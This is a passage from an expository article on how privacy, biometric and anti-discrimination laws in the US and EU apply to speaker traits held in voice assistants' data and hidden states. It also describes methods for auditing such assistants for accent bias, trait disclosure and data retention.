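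The two sides then disagreed over what Meta had to reveal. Delgado wanted to know what Meta could do with voice data as well as what it had done. Meta replied that BIPA doesn't cover technology that could use a recording to create other data that could in turn identify someone. In a January 2025 order in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California overruled Meta's objection and told the company to answer without limiting itself to technology already set up for Illinois users.

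In May 2026 Illston refused to end the case in Meta's favour, and the court unsealed the decision in June, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). Delgado had presented evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a law firm's account of the ruling, reports that Illston also rejected the argument that only a formal enrolment can produce a voiceprint, but declined to define the point at which a recording becomes one. In July she denied Meta permission for an immediate appeal, saying that *Zellmer* already supplied the legal standard (MLex, *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*, 2026). None of these rulings establishes that Meta broke the law, but they allow a trial to decide whether Meta could identify Delgado by her voice.

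If courts apply the capability test to hidden states, it would cover many speech models. Kuzmin and colleagues could match speakers from a voice assistant's hidden states, which is good evidence that those states can be used to identify people, but only after training a separate network. On Meta's argument, the hidden states wouldn't count until a company built such a network, because they would only be data from which a voiceprint could be made.

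Both positions have awkward consequences. Meta's would let a company store material from which it could identify millions of people, as long as it postponed the final step. The opposite position would make it hard to exclude any recording, even an answering machine message, because free software can compute a voiceprint from ordinary audio. That is hard to reconcile with the Illinois Act, which lists voiceprints but not recordings.

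*Carpenter v. McDonald's* concerned a voice assistant that took drive-through orders. According to *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, an article by the compliance company Kaamel, the court held in 2022 that no single characteristic, such as pitch, volume or accent, can uniquely identify a person. The claim survived because the customer alleged that the system combined its measurements to recognise repeat customers.

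### Lawsuits over Alexa, Walmart and Zoom

The case against Amazon is more about notice than technology, because its Voice ID feature is designed to recognise people. To enrol, a user speaks several phrases into the Alexa app, and the software learns to match later speech to that user. The enrolment screen asks the user to "authorize the creation, use, improvement, and storage of your voice ID". The plaintiffs argue that no screen told them Amazon was creating a voiceprint or a biometric identifier. Maatman and Zmick explain in *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed* that the judge interpreted the duty to give notice strictly in November 2023. Telling people that Alexa will learn their voice may therefore not be enough.

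In *Gunderson v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2025), a federal judge in the Northern District of Illinois allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon created a voiceprint on or after 27 June 2014. Amazon has admitted that about 1.18 million Alexa users with an Illinois billing address had enrolled their voices at some point up to June 2023. At one award each, damages would be about $1.18 billion for negligent violations or $5.9 billion for reckless or intentional ones. Since 2024, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has limited each person to one award for repeated collection by the same method.

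Amazon denies the allegations and argues that two of the three named plaintiffs gave up their right to complain by enrolling with full knowledge in 2022, three years after the lawsuit began. The judge noted that courts disagree about whether BIPA allows this defence. On 13 March 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to hear Amazon's appeal against the class certification. A first mediation produced no settlement, and the parties scheduled a second for 29 October, according to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025, since updated).

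The complaints against Walmart and Zoom are at a much earlier stage, and their contents are allegations. TechRepublic's *Walmart Accused of Creating Voiceprints From Customer Service Calls* (2026) reports that two Illinois customers, Carol Krupke and Jeanne Thomas, sued Walmart on 4 August 2026. They allege that the company's customer service line uses AI to create a voiceprint that can identify callers in future. *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints* (Robert, 2026) quotes the message they say callers hear, which mentions recording "for business purposes, including fraud prevention". The plaintiffs acknowledge that Walmart's privacy policy mentions biometric information, but say a policy doesn't replace a written explanation and a signed release. Amber Smith makes a similar allegation about calls to local stores in a separate complaint, listed in the AI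 Incident Database's *Incident 1622*.

The Zoom complaint of 25 September 2026 relies on an experiment. Zoom's AI Companion allegedly works out who said what in a meeting by comparing numerical profiles of the participants' voices, which the plaintiffs call voiceprints. The plaintiffs recorded a meeting in which some guests had no Zoom account. They gave the audio, along with short, unlabelled voice samples recorded separately, to Scribe, a Zoom developer tool that reportedly runs on the same technology. According to Richards (2026), in *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*, the complaint alleges that Scribe matched each sample to the right person's speech throughout the meeting.

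If accurate, this result would be stronger evidence than a showing that the software could separate "speaker 1" from "speaker 2". A system can tell speakers apart using temporary numbers that are useless once the meeting ends, but matching a separate recording requires a description of the voice that works outside the meeting. However, the plaintiffs tested Scribe, not AI Companion, and Zoom may dispute that the two handle voices alike. The test also doesn't show whether Zoom keeps the profiles.

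### Recordings used to train models

In May 2026, Illinois voice professionals filed nine related lawsuits alleging that companies had derived voiceprints from the plaintiffs' public recordings to develop AI systems. Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data* lists questions these cases raise, including whether the resulting data could identify a speaker and where the conduct took place.

Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed by a law firm, names three Meta speech models: Voicebox, MMS and SeamlessM4T. It also lists what Meta paid over earlier biometric claims, including $68.5 million over Instagram and $1.4 billion in a settlement with Texas, whose biometric law also covers voiceprints. Google and Meta have asked the courts to dismiss the claims against them. According to Kaamel, they argue that the plaintiffs can't show which recordings were in the training data. Google also argues that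 nobody has alleged its synthetic voices would be recognised as a plaintiff's.

The plaintiffs are at a disadvantage because only the companies have the training records. A court would also have to decide whether a company "captures" a voiceprint when a model's hidden states exist in a computer's memory for only a fraction of a second. A trained model's weights reflect millions of recordings and don't normally include a separate entry for each speaker. During training, however, the model computes hidden states for every clip, and an encoder's hidden states often identify the speaker.

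Some plaintiffs avoid the question of what counts as a voiceprint by suing under wiretap laws, which protect the content of conversations. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe a case against SoundHound, whose voice agent allegedly answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant, transcribed it and kept the data to improve its models. The caller says she was told only that the call would be recorded. Her claim doesn't depend on whether the system learned anything from the sound of her voice, so cascaded assistants are as exposed to such claims as end-to-end ones.

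### How purpose matters in California and the EU

The California Consumer Privacy Act defines biometric information as characteristics that a company uses, or intends to use, to establish someone's identity. Its examples include voice recordings from which an identifier template, such as a voiceprint, "can be extracted", which suggests a test based on what is possible rather than on what the company intends. The stricter category of sensitive personal information covers biometric information only when a company processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a consumer".

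Californians can ask a company to limit its use of sensitive information, but this right doesn't apply to information processed "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". A company that stores hidden states only to improve transcription could rely on that exception. Individuals can sue under this Act only over certain data breaches, so enforcement otherwise depends on the state.

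A California case that Meta won in 2026 did not test these definitions. Nicholas Robinson, a California resident, sued under an anti-hacking law, alleging that Meta had taken his voiceprint during a Messenger call. Judge Charles Breyer ruled on 15 September that Robinson had consented by accepting Meta's terms of service, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). Much the same conduct by Meta therefore had a different result in the same federal court district. General terms were enough to defeat Robinson's claim, but BIPA requires a specific written notice and release.

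In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, so a recording or hidden state linked to a user's account is personal data regardless of what it reveals. The company needs a legal basis for processing it and must explain what the processing is for. Article 9 also generally prohibits processing special categories of data, with exceptions such as explicit consent. One of these categories is "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person".

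The GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data cover voice data only if the data result from technical processing that allows or confirms unique identification and the company processes them for that purpose. The regulation's preamble likewise treats photographs as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow identification. A voiceprint used to unlock a bank account meets both conditions. The hidden states of an assistant that sets timers probably meet only the first, even if a probe could identify the speaker from them.

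The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued guidelines on voice assistants in 2021. The guidelines treat voice data as inherently biometric in the everyday sense, but apply Article 9 of the GDPR when a service uses the data to identify the user. They also recommend that companies create, store and match voice templates on the user's device.

### When a guess about health becomes sensitive data

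Article 9 also covers "data concerning health", with no condition about identification or purpose. The GDPR defines this as personal data related to physical or mental health that reveal information about a person's health status. A doctor's note clearly qualifies, but a company's guess that a caller has Parkinson's disease is a less obvious case, because the guess may be wrong and comes from a recording that contains no medical statement.

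In case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that publishing data liable to disclose sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing a special category of data. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and the state ethics commission published parts of such declarations online. The published parts could include the name of a spouse or partner. A reader can deduce sexual orientation by comparing that name with the name of the person making the declaration.

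The same reasoning extends to health, because Article 9 lists both, and the court applied it in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024). It held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), it had held that Article 9's prohibition applies regardless of whether the information revealed is correct or the company is seeking sensitive information.

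These judgments matter for the illness detectors that performed poorly in medical tests. Article 9 applies to a company that labels a customer "probably depressed" even if its software is barely better than guessing. An insurer that acts on a false label has still processed health data, and the customer can demand to see the label and have it corrected. BIPA would not protect the same label.

The law is less clear about recordings from which nobody has yet inferred anything about the speaker. Read literally, the judgments could turn every voice recording into health data, since an expert might hear hoarseness or slurred consonants in it. The European Data Protection Board avoided this conclusion for video. In its guidelines on cameras, it stated that footage of someone in a wheelchair isn't automatically special-category data, and that Article 9 applies when someone processes footage to deduce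 such information. Under the same approach, Article 9 would cover software that screens calls for dementia, but not a speech recogniser whose hidden states happen to differ between patients and healthy people.

The court disregarded the company's aim, while the Board's guidance depends on what someone does with the footage. One way to reconcile the two is to consider how much work the inference takes. A reader could easily infer orientation from a partner's name, but detecting Parkinson's from 1,280 numbers requires a classifier trained on labelled recordings of patients. That distinction weakens if a user can get the answer by asking the assistant.

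Washington State's My Health My Data Act explicitly covers information that a company links to a consumer's health and has "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", including by machine learning. Companies generally need consent to collect such data beyond what a requested service requires, and consumers can sue. The definition applies only if the company makes the link, so it doesn't cover a health sign that nobody has looked for.

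### Emotion and sorting people by voice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to their purpose. Its definition of biometric data is wider than the GDPR's because it doesn't require that the data allow unique identification. Measurements of how someone speaks can therefore count as biometric data even if they couldn't uniquely identify the speaker.

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that breach the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover. The ban covers systems that use biometric data. According to guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025, it does not cover software that infers mood from written text. Under this Act at least, a manager could therefore lawfully run sentiment analysis on the transcript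 of an employee's call, but not use software that detects anger in the recording. The ban could likewise apply to an end-to-end assistant that infers emotion from audio but not to a cascade that infers it only from a transcript.

Under the Act's preamble, noting that a person is whispering or has raised her voice is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions, so a system that warns of a tired pilot is outside the ban. The Commission's guidelines interpret the medical exception narrowly and don't allow employers to use it to detect burnout or depression among staff. That reading would threaten companies that sell voice-based mental health screening to employers, as one company interviewed by Yuhan and colleagues already does.

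Customers have less protection than employees. Under the guidelines, for example, the ban doesn't cover a call centre that tracks callers' anger or impatience to help its staff respond. If the software also scored the staff's emotions, it would be unlawful. Both voices are usually on the same recording, so a call centre would have to make sure its software analyses only the customer's.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is lawful, but since 2 August 2026 whoever uses the system has had to inform the people exposed to it. The same duty applies to biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on their biometric data. The Act bans categorisation that sorts individuals to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

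That list omits sex, age, health and accent, the traits companies are most likely to want. A system that sorts callers by accent would break the ban if its aim was to infer race. A system that used accent only to choose a suitable speech recogniser might not count as categorisation, because the definition excludes sorting that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons.

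It isn't clear how these rules apply to a general assistant that replies more gently to a frustrated user. The definition covers a system "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions", and a developer could argue that its assistant's purpose is conversation. But under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's "promotional or sales materials and statements", so advertising the assistant's ability to sense frustration would weaken that argument. If a regulator rejected the argument, businesses using the assistant would have to tell callers about this ability, and employers might have to switch it off for their staff.

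In 2022, before the AI Act, Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints, then well over 600,000 euros, under the GDPR for analysing recorded customer service calls with AI. The software looked for keywords and estimated the speaker's emotional state, and the bank used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to ring back. The bank told callers that it recorded calls for purposes such as quality control but didn't mention that it analysed their voices.

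The bank relied on its legitimate interest in keeping customers and improving its service. The authority found that the bank hadn't properly weighed this interest against the callers' rights and had given them no effective way to object. The bank's own impact assessment had rated the processing as high risk without providing real safeguards. The authority could reach this result under the ordinary rules on transparency, legal basis and the right to object, without classifying emotion as special-category data. The result also didn't depend on how well the software detected anger.

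### Which assessments a company owes

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. Examples include large-scale processing of special categories of data and extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about people. The company must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, assess the risks and set out its safeguards. The European Data Protection Board considers it very likely that voice assistants require an assessment. Companies usually keep these assessments internal and must consult their regulator only if a high risk remains after the safeguards. The Hungarian bank carried out an assessment and still launched its system.

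The AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems that recognise emotions or categorise people by sensitive characteristics, and many used for hiring, credit scoring or pricing life or health insurance. Providers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records, allow human oversight and pass a conformity assessment before sale. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems of this kind.

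Providers of emotion recognition and other biometric systems can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise an outside body must examine the system. Providers of other stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, can assess their own. Some users of high-risk systems, such as public bodies and certain insurers, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

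The Act requires providers to declare their system's accuracy and to use sufficiently representative data. It doesn't require them to test the system on speakers it wasn't trained on, so a provider could in principle declare an inflated score like the one Yeh and colleagues obtained for depression when the training data included the test speakers. Technical standards could add this requirement.

Responsibility can also move from the developer to its customer. If a bank instructs a general-purpose assistant to score callers' moods, it changes the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one and becomes the provider under the Act. The bank would then be responsible for the conformity assessment, even though it has no access to the model's hidden states and may not know how the model was trained.

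California regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 require companies to conduct risk assessments for certain activities, including processing sensitive personal information and using personal information to train emotion-recognition technology. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that were already under way.

Anti-discrimination law covers how companies treat people rather than what data they hold. EU directives prohibit discrimination by race, ethnic origin or sex at work and in access to goods and services. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to disprove it. For disability and age, the directives cover employment but not customers in general, although many national laws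 go further. A caller with dysarthria would depend on those national laws if a voice assistant kept misunderstanding them.

American employment law also covers practices with unequal effects, though the federal government has pulled back from enforcing this part of the law since 2025. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has explicitly prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Under a common rule of thumb, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four fifths between two groups' selection rates is a warning sign. GPT-4o chose female voices for promotion at 0.54 times the rate of male voices, which would prompt an inquiry, but the sample of voices was too small to settle it.

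The same rule would miss a problem that appeared in larger tests. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 made nearly twice as many errors with a Mandarin accent as with an American one, but the ratio of correct answers between the two accents is 0.94, which looks harmless.

### Traits that a model holds and nobody reads

| Rule | What brings a voice under it | Status of a stored trait that nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
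| Illinois BIPA | Data that can identify the speaker | Covered if the data can identify the speaker; the Act doesn't protect sex, age or mood as such |
| California, sensitive information | Processing meant to identify the speaker, or analysis of their health | Largely outside |
| GDPR, ordinary rules | Any data linked to an identifiable person | Covered |
| GDPR Article 9, biometric data | Processing for unique identification | Outside |
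| GDPR Article 9, health data | Data that reveal health, including by deduction | Disputed |
| AI Act, emotion and categorisation | A system meant to infer emotions or assign categories | Outside |
| Anti-discrimination law | Worse treatment of a protected group | Covered only if the trait changes the outcome |

People also need some evidence of harm to bring a case in an American federal court. In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that Google had given its Gemini AI access to their email, chats and meetings by default. Bleicher and Landis report that the court dismissed the claim in July 2026 because the users hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended the claim. Someone whose accent was encoded in the hidden states of a company's speech model but never extracted would face the same obstacle, and would have no practical way of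 discovering that it was there.

The main argument for extending the rules is that a developer can quickly train a model to use a trait it already stores, as Yang and colleagues did. If the law applies only once the model is trained to use the trait, a company can collect voice data for years under light rules, then change its policy and exploit all of it. The GDPR would require the company to check whether the new purpose was compatible with the old one, but users would have to trust it to do so. Theft is another reason to extend the rules, since a thief isn't bound by the company's stated purpose.

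However, a rule that applied to any system that encodes a trait would cover nearly every speech system. A hospital's dictation software would need the same explicit consent as software that screens for dementia, and people would soon click through the notices without reading them. Companies would also struggle to prove compliance, because a probe that fails to find a trait doesn't show that the trait is absent. And some of the traits people most fear revealing, such as depression, are barely detectable in the voice of a new speaker, so a broad rule would lend credibility to products that claim to detect them but don't work.

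A narrower extension would cover storage and transfer. Hidden states that exist only while an assistant composes its reply pose little risk to the speaker, but states that a company keeps or sends elsewhere can be used in much the same way as the recording. The law could give those states the same retention limits, security and deletion rights as the audio, without anyone having to decide which traits they contain. BIPA's capability test, if it survives in *Delgado*, would provide some of these protections for states that can identify the speaker. EU regulators could now impose most of them under the GDPR, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose and requires companies to build that limit into their systems. A company whose assistant needs only the words should therefore already have to justify keeping anything else about the voice.

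## How a voice assistant could be audited

Companies usually don't publish their legally required assessments, so outsiders need another way to find out what a voice assistant does with a speaker's voice. An audit has to check separately whether a trait of the speaker can be read from the model, whether it changes the assistant's answers, whether the assistant reveals it, and what data the company keeps.

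Suppose a bank uses an end-to-end assistant to answer its phones and decide whether to waive late fees. An auditor wants to find out what the system does with callers' accents, and whether callers with an Indian accent get the same decisions as callers with a southern English one.

### Reading the accent from hidden states

The auditor starts with recordings of people whose accents she knows. She runs them through the model and trains a linear probe for accent at every stage, from the encoder's first layer to the language model's last, testing each probe on speakers left out of its training data. She can't stop at the layer where the accent is easiest to read, because the model may use it at another layer. Bourrel and colleagues found that probes read the speaker's sex best at layer 9 of Whisper's encoder, while steering reduced word errors most at layer 23. Across layers, the two measures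 were practically uncorrelated (0.004).

The auditor compares each probe's score with the score from always guessing the most common accent and with the score of a classifier that receives only the transcript. The transcript matters because words alone can reveal a caller's background, as when an Indian caller asks the bank to "prepone" a payment. The auditor also tests the probe on a different collection of recordings from the one used to train it, since probes for Parkinson's disease lost much of their accuracy when the collection changed.

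If a probe beats all these comparisons, anyone who has the hidden states can recover the accent, but the assistant doesn't necessarily use it. A score no better than chance shows much less, because another classifier might still succeed.

### Random labels as a control

A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in a text a random label and kept that label each time the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as

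selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

Linear probes were more selective than larger networks of similar accuracy, which is a reason for the auditor to prefer them.

As a control, an auditor can give each speaker a random accent label, keep it for all of that speaker's clips, and train a probe to predict it. If the same people appear in training and testing, the control shows how high a probe can score by recognising them. If the test uses only new speakers, the probe should score about 50 percent with two accents. A score well above that over many random draws means that some speakers are in both sets. This control can't detect a person who appears under two names, because each name gets its own random label.

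A second kind of control can expose a corpus effect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes it for text models, where a probe might score well just by identifying a hidden state's position. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states from the same position, which preserved only the link between position and label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

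An auditor can shuffle the accent labels among speakers within each collection of recordings. Suppose 80 percent of the speakers in one collection have an Indian accent, compared with 20 percent in another of the same size. A probe that recognises only each collection's microphone will be right 80 percent of the time. A control trained on fully random labels would score about 50 percent, so the probe would appear to beat it by 30 points. A control trained on labels shuffled within collections also scores about 80 percent, so a probe trained on the true labels that scores 84 percent beats it by only four points.

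Researchers have criticised random-label controls on two grounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is artificially simple, because it gives each word only one label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. This matters more for emotion than for accent, which stays much the same from call to call, so an auditor testing for emotion should shuffle the labels among each speaker's own clips. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, so the auditor shouldn't use selectivity to rank two assistants.

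### Swapping the caller's voice

To find out whether the accent affects decisions, the auditor writes a set of fee requests and has people with both accents record the same words. She plays the recordings to the assistant, which runs with the bank's own instructions, and counts the fee waivers each group receives. If the recording conditions match, a consistent difference between the groups must come from how the callers sound.

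An audit should resemble a real call. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested whether audio models could judge whether a reply suited a speaker's tone. In the single-utterance tests, a speech synthesiser said the same words in two tones, and a language model wrote a suitable reply to each. Some models could match two recordings with two replies but did much worse when they heard one recording and had to choose the reply. An assistant may likewise behave differently when it compares two callers than when it hears only one. An audit should also include longer conversations, because *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) describes biases in hiring decisions that appeared only over several turns.

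If an audit finds no difference between accents, the assistant may have ignored the accent, or the recordings may not have conveyed it. Miller and colleagues separated such explanations for tone by asking models to name the tone, then giving them the tone in writing and asking for the right reply. They also tested human listeners, who chose the intended reply a median of 63 percent of the time on single utterances, where guessing would give 50 percent, and scored 88 to 94 percent on longer conversations. An auditor should have people identify the accents in the recordings before testing the assistant, especially if a speech synthesiser made the recordings.

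Differences other than accent between the groups being compared can also mislead an auditor. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) note that studies disagree on whether speech recognisers serve women better or worse than men, although most recognisers tend to be biased against the same groups. They suspect that the studies' methods explain the disagreement. For example, one group may have noisier recordings, or more speakers with an illness that affects speech. They suggest checking a test by comparing two middle-aged groups. Voices change little in middle age, so a significant gap between these groups probably indicates a flaw in the test.

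They also suggest that researchers might leave out extreme speakers when a group is small. That may suit a study of typical performance, but it is a poor rule for an audit, because the auditor most needs to find the callers whom the assistant treats worst.

### How many voices the test needs

Suppose the assistant waives the fee for 50 percent of callers with a southern English accent, and the auditor wants to detect a drop to 40 percent for callers with an Indian accent. Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions* gives the usual formula for the number of independent trials in each group:

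n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value of z_α/2 is 1.96 for a test at the 5 percent level, which raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no real difference. The value of z_β is 0.84 for 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop if it is real. So

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² = 7.84 × 49 ≈ 384.2

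and the auditor needs 385 trials per group. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from a Cambridge research unit, gives 389.

Detecting smaller gaps takes many more trials, about 1,560 per group for a drop from 50 to 45 percent. By the same formula, detecting even a gap as wide as the one in GPT-4o's promotion advice takes about 40 voices of each sex, roughly twice as many as He and colleagues had.

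Calls from the same person are not independent trials. If a rasp in one voice lowers its chances of a waiver, it probably does so in every call. In the extreme case, each voice always gets the same decision, and 20 voices give only 20 results however often they call. The effective number of trials is

n_eff = v·m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where v is the number of voices, m is the number of calls from each, and ρ is the correlation between decisions on the same voice, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.2, 20 voices making 20 calls each provide 400 / 4.8, or about 83 independent trials. With unlimited calls, they would still provide no more than 20 / 0.2, or 100. Replaying an identical clip can add nothing at all. He and colleagues set GPT-4o to choose its most likely output every time, which makes its answers repeatable.

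Herron and colleagues make the same point about speech recognition, where researchers compare average error rates. Their formula is

n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ² / δ²

where δ is the gap between the groups and σ is how much error rates vary between speakers. For a gap of 10 percentage points and a σ of 15, the answer is about 35 speakers per group. That is far fewer than 385 because an error rate averaged over many words contains more information than a single yes or no. More clips make each speaker's rate more precise, but they don't make the speakers any more alike.

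The auditor therefore recruits 140 people with each accent and has each person make five calls with different scripts. If ρ is 0.2, the 700 calls per group count as 389 independent trials. She can't know ρ in advance, so she estimates it from a small pilot.

Suppose the assistant waives the fee in 350 of 700 calls from one group and 280 of 700 from the other. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent range of about 3 to 17. Treating all the calls as independent would wrongly narrow that range to 5 to 15. The result is good evidence of unequal treatment, but the ratio of the two rates is exactly 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule of thumb from employment law.

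The auditor still has to find the cause of the gap. She can ask the assistant to repeat each request, and she can run the same recordings through a cascade. If the assistant repeats the requests correctly and the gap disappears in the cascade, mishearing is unlikely to be the cause.

The number of trials grows quickly when an auditor tests combinations of traits. Two sexes and four accents make eight groups, which need 3,080 independent trials. Eight groups also allow 28 pairwise comparisons, and at the 5 percent level one or two of those would look significant by chance. The auditor should choose the important comparisons beforehand or correct for the number of comparisons.

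### Asking the assistant about the caller

To test disclosure, the auditor asks the assistant what accent a caller has, and scores accuracy and refusals separately. Suppose the auditor plays 400 calls, 100 in each of four accents, and the assistant refuses 300 times and answers correctly in 60 of the other 100. Counting refusals as mistakes, as HearSay did, gives an accuracy of 15 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy among the answered calls is 60 percent, but if 60 of those callers had an Indian accent, an assistant that always answered "Indian" would score the same. The auditor therefore has to calculate chance accuracy from the mix of accents in the answered calls, and check what the assistant guesses when the audio is empty.

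The wording of the instructions also matters. He and colleagues tried five sets of instructions when they asked GPT-4o to name public figures, and took the majority answer. An auditor concerned with misuse should instead count a trait as disclosed if any one wording reliably elicits it, because a determined user would try several. The auditor should choose that wording on one set of callers and score it on another, since a wording can do well on the first set by chance.

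Indirect questions can reveal a trait that the assistant refuses to name. For example, the bank might ask for a short note on each call, and the note might refer to the caller as "she". That pronoun can come from the subject of the call as well as from the voice. In *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026), 92 percent of models' summaries added a gendered pronoun, and it mostly followed the subject of the speech. But Gemini used "she" for female voices at least 83 percent of the time whatever the subject, which suggests that the voice influenced its choice. To separate the two influences, the auditor has to play stereotypically male, neutral and female requests in both men's and women's voices.

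A correct answer well above chance proves that the assistant can reveal the trait. A refusal proves only that one wording failed.

### What the company keeps

The bank or its supplier may keep recordings, transcripts, hidden states, voiceprints and labels such as "frustrated". The auditor needs to know how long each is kept, who receives it and whether it is used for training. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou et al., 2026) lists further risks, including leaks between turns, sessions and people who share a device, and the disclosure of background voices. The auditor could add tests for these risks, such as a call in which someone in the background mentions a medical appointment.

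An outsider can test whether a voice assistant remembers her voice. She can call once and give a name, then call the next day from another number to see whether the assistant recognises her. If it does with no other clue, the company has kept something that identifies her voice. The company may still have the recording even if the assistant doesn't recognise her. In the EU she can also request a copy of her personal data, but she has to rely on the company's own search.

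An auditor with access to internal records can run a stronger test. She makes calls from test accounts and says an odd phrase, such as "purple lighthouse", in each call. After the promised deletion date, she searches storage, backups, training collections and contractors' copies for the phrase. This search will find transcripts but not hidden states, which contain no readable words. To find those, she can run her original recording through the same version of the model and look for stored hidden states that closely match the ones it produces. She also needs a list of every system that receives data from a call, so that she knows where to search.

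### Who can run which test

| Question | Through the product | With hidden states | With internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a trait be read? | Only if the assistant reveals it | Probes at every stage | Seldom needed |
| Does it change decisions? | Voice swaps | Changes to the hidden states, to find where the effect arises | Past decisions compared by group |
| Does the assistant disclose it? | Direct and indirect questions | Seldom needed | Notes and labels passed to staff or other companies |
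| What does the company keep? | Signs of memory and data requests | Tests of whether stored states identify speakers | Storage, deletion and sharing |

Anyone can probe an open model such as Whisper, but only OpenAI can probe GPT-Live unless it gives others access. A company could run an auditor's code on its own servers and return only the scores. This would protect the model, but there would need to be some way to check that the company had run the code faithfully. The bank can swap voices and inspect its own records, but it probably can't see the hidden states of a model it rents.

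Access also depends on permission. He and colleagues note that OpenAI's policies protect good-faith safety testing, but a company that forbids such tests could close testers' accounts. Even a permitted audit covers only the version tested, so the auditor has to repeat the voice swaps after each update.

### Existing tests of speech privacy

The VoicePrivacy Challenge is the field's main shared test of systems that disguise voices. For the 2026 edition, Miao and colleagues set minimum equal error rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, and ranked the systems that reached each level by how well they preserved words and emotion. The contest doesn't penalise systems that leave age or accent detectable, and it rewards those that keep emotion readable. The organisers, Tomashenko and colleagues, acknowledge that the equal error rate doesn't reflect the legal criteria for anonymity.

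Those criteria come from an opinion that EU privacy regulators issued in 2014. Data are anonymous if nobody can single out a person's record, link records of the same person or infer further information about them. Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization*, turned the first two into measurements, which France's data protection authority validated. Linkability is the share of searches in which the right speaker ranks first among all the candidates. Singling out is the chance that an attacker's rule selects exactly one person from a group of N. A random rule that picks each person with probability 1/N succeeds with probability

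(1 − 1/N)^(N−1) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37 percent

so only a higher rate indicates a leak.

One test used one of the challenge's example disguises against an attacker who had the same software. With one clip per speaker, linkability was 77 percent among 20 candidates and 21 percent among 10,000. The equal error rate stayed between about 10 and 20 percent throughout. With 30 clips per speaker, linkability rose as high as 96 percent. The legal measures show how the risk depends on the size of the search and the amount of speech, which the equal error rate largely fails to reflect.

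The framework leaves out inference. Vauquier and colleagues call an attack based on inferred traits highly unrealistic today, because software can extract few traits and makes mistakes. The omission matters because Rahman and colleagues have since shown that such traits can single people out in a small group despite the errors. All four members of Vauquier's team work for Nijta, a company that sells voice anonymisation and could benefit from a favourable choice of test, although the regulator's review offers some protection against this. The legal concepts are also disputed. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) notes that earlier work found specific failures in how regulators interpret singling out.

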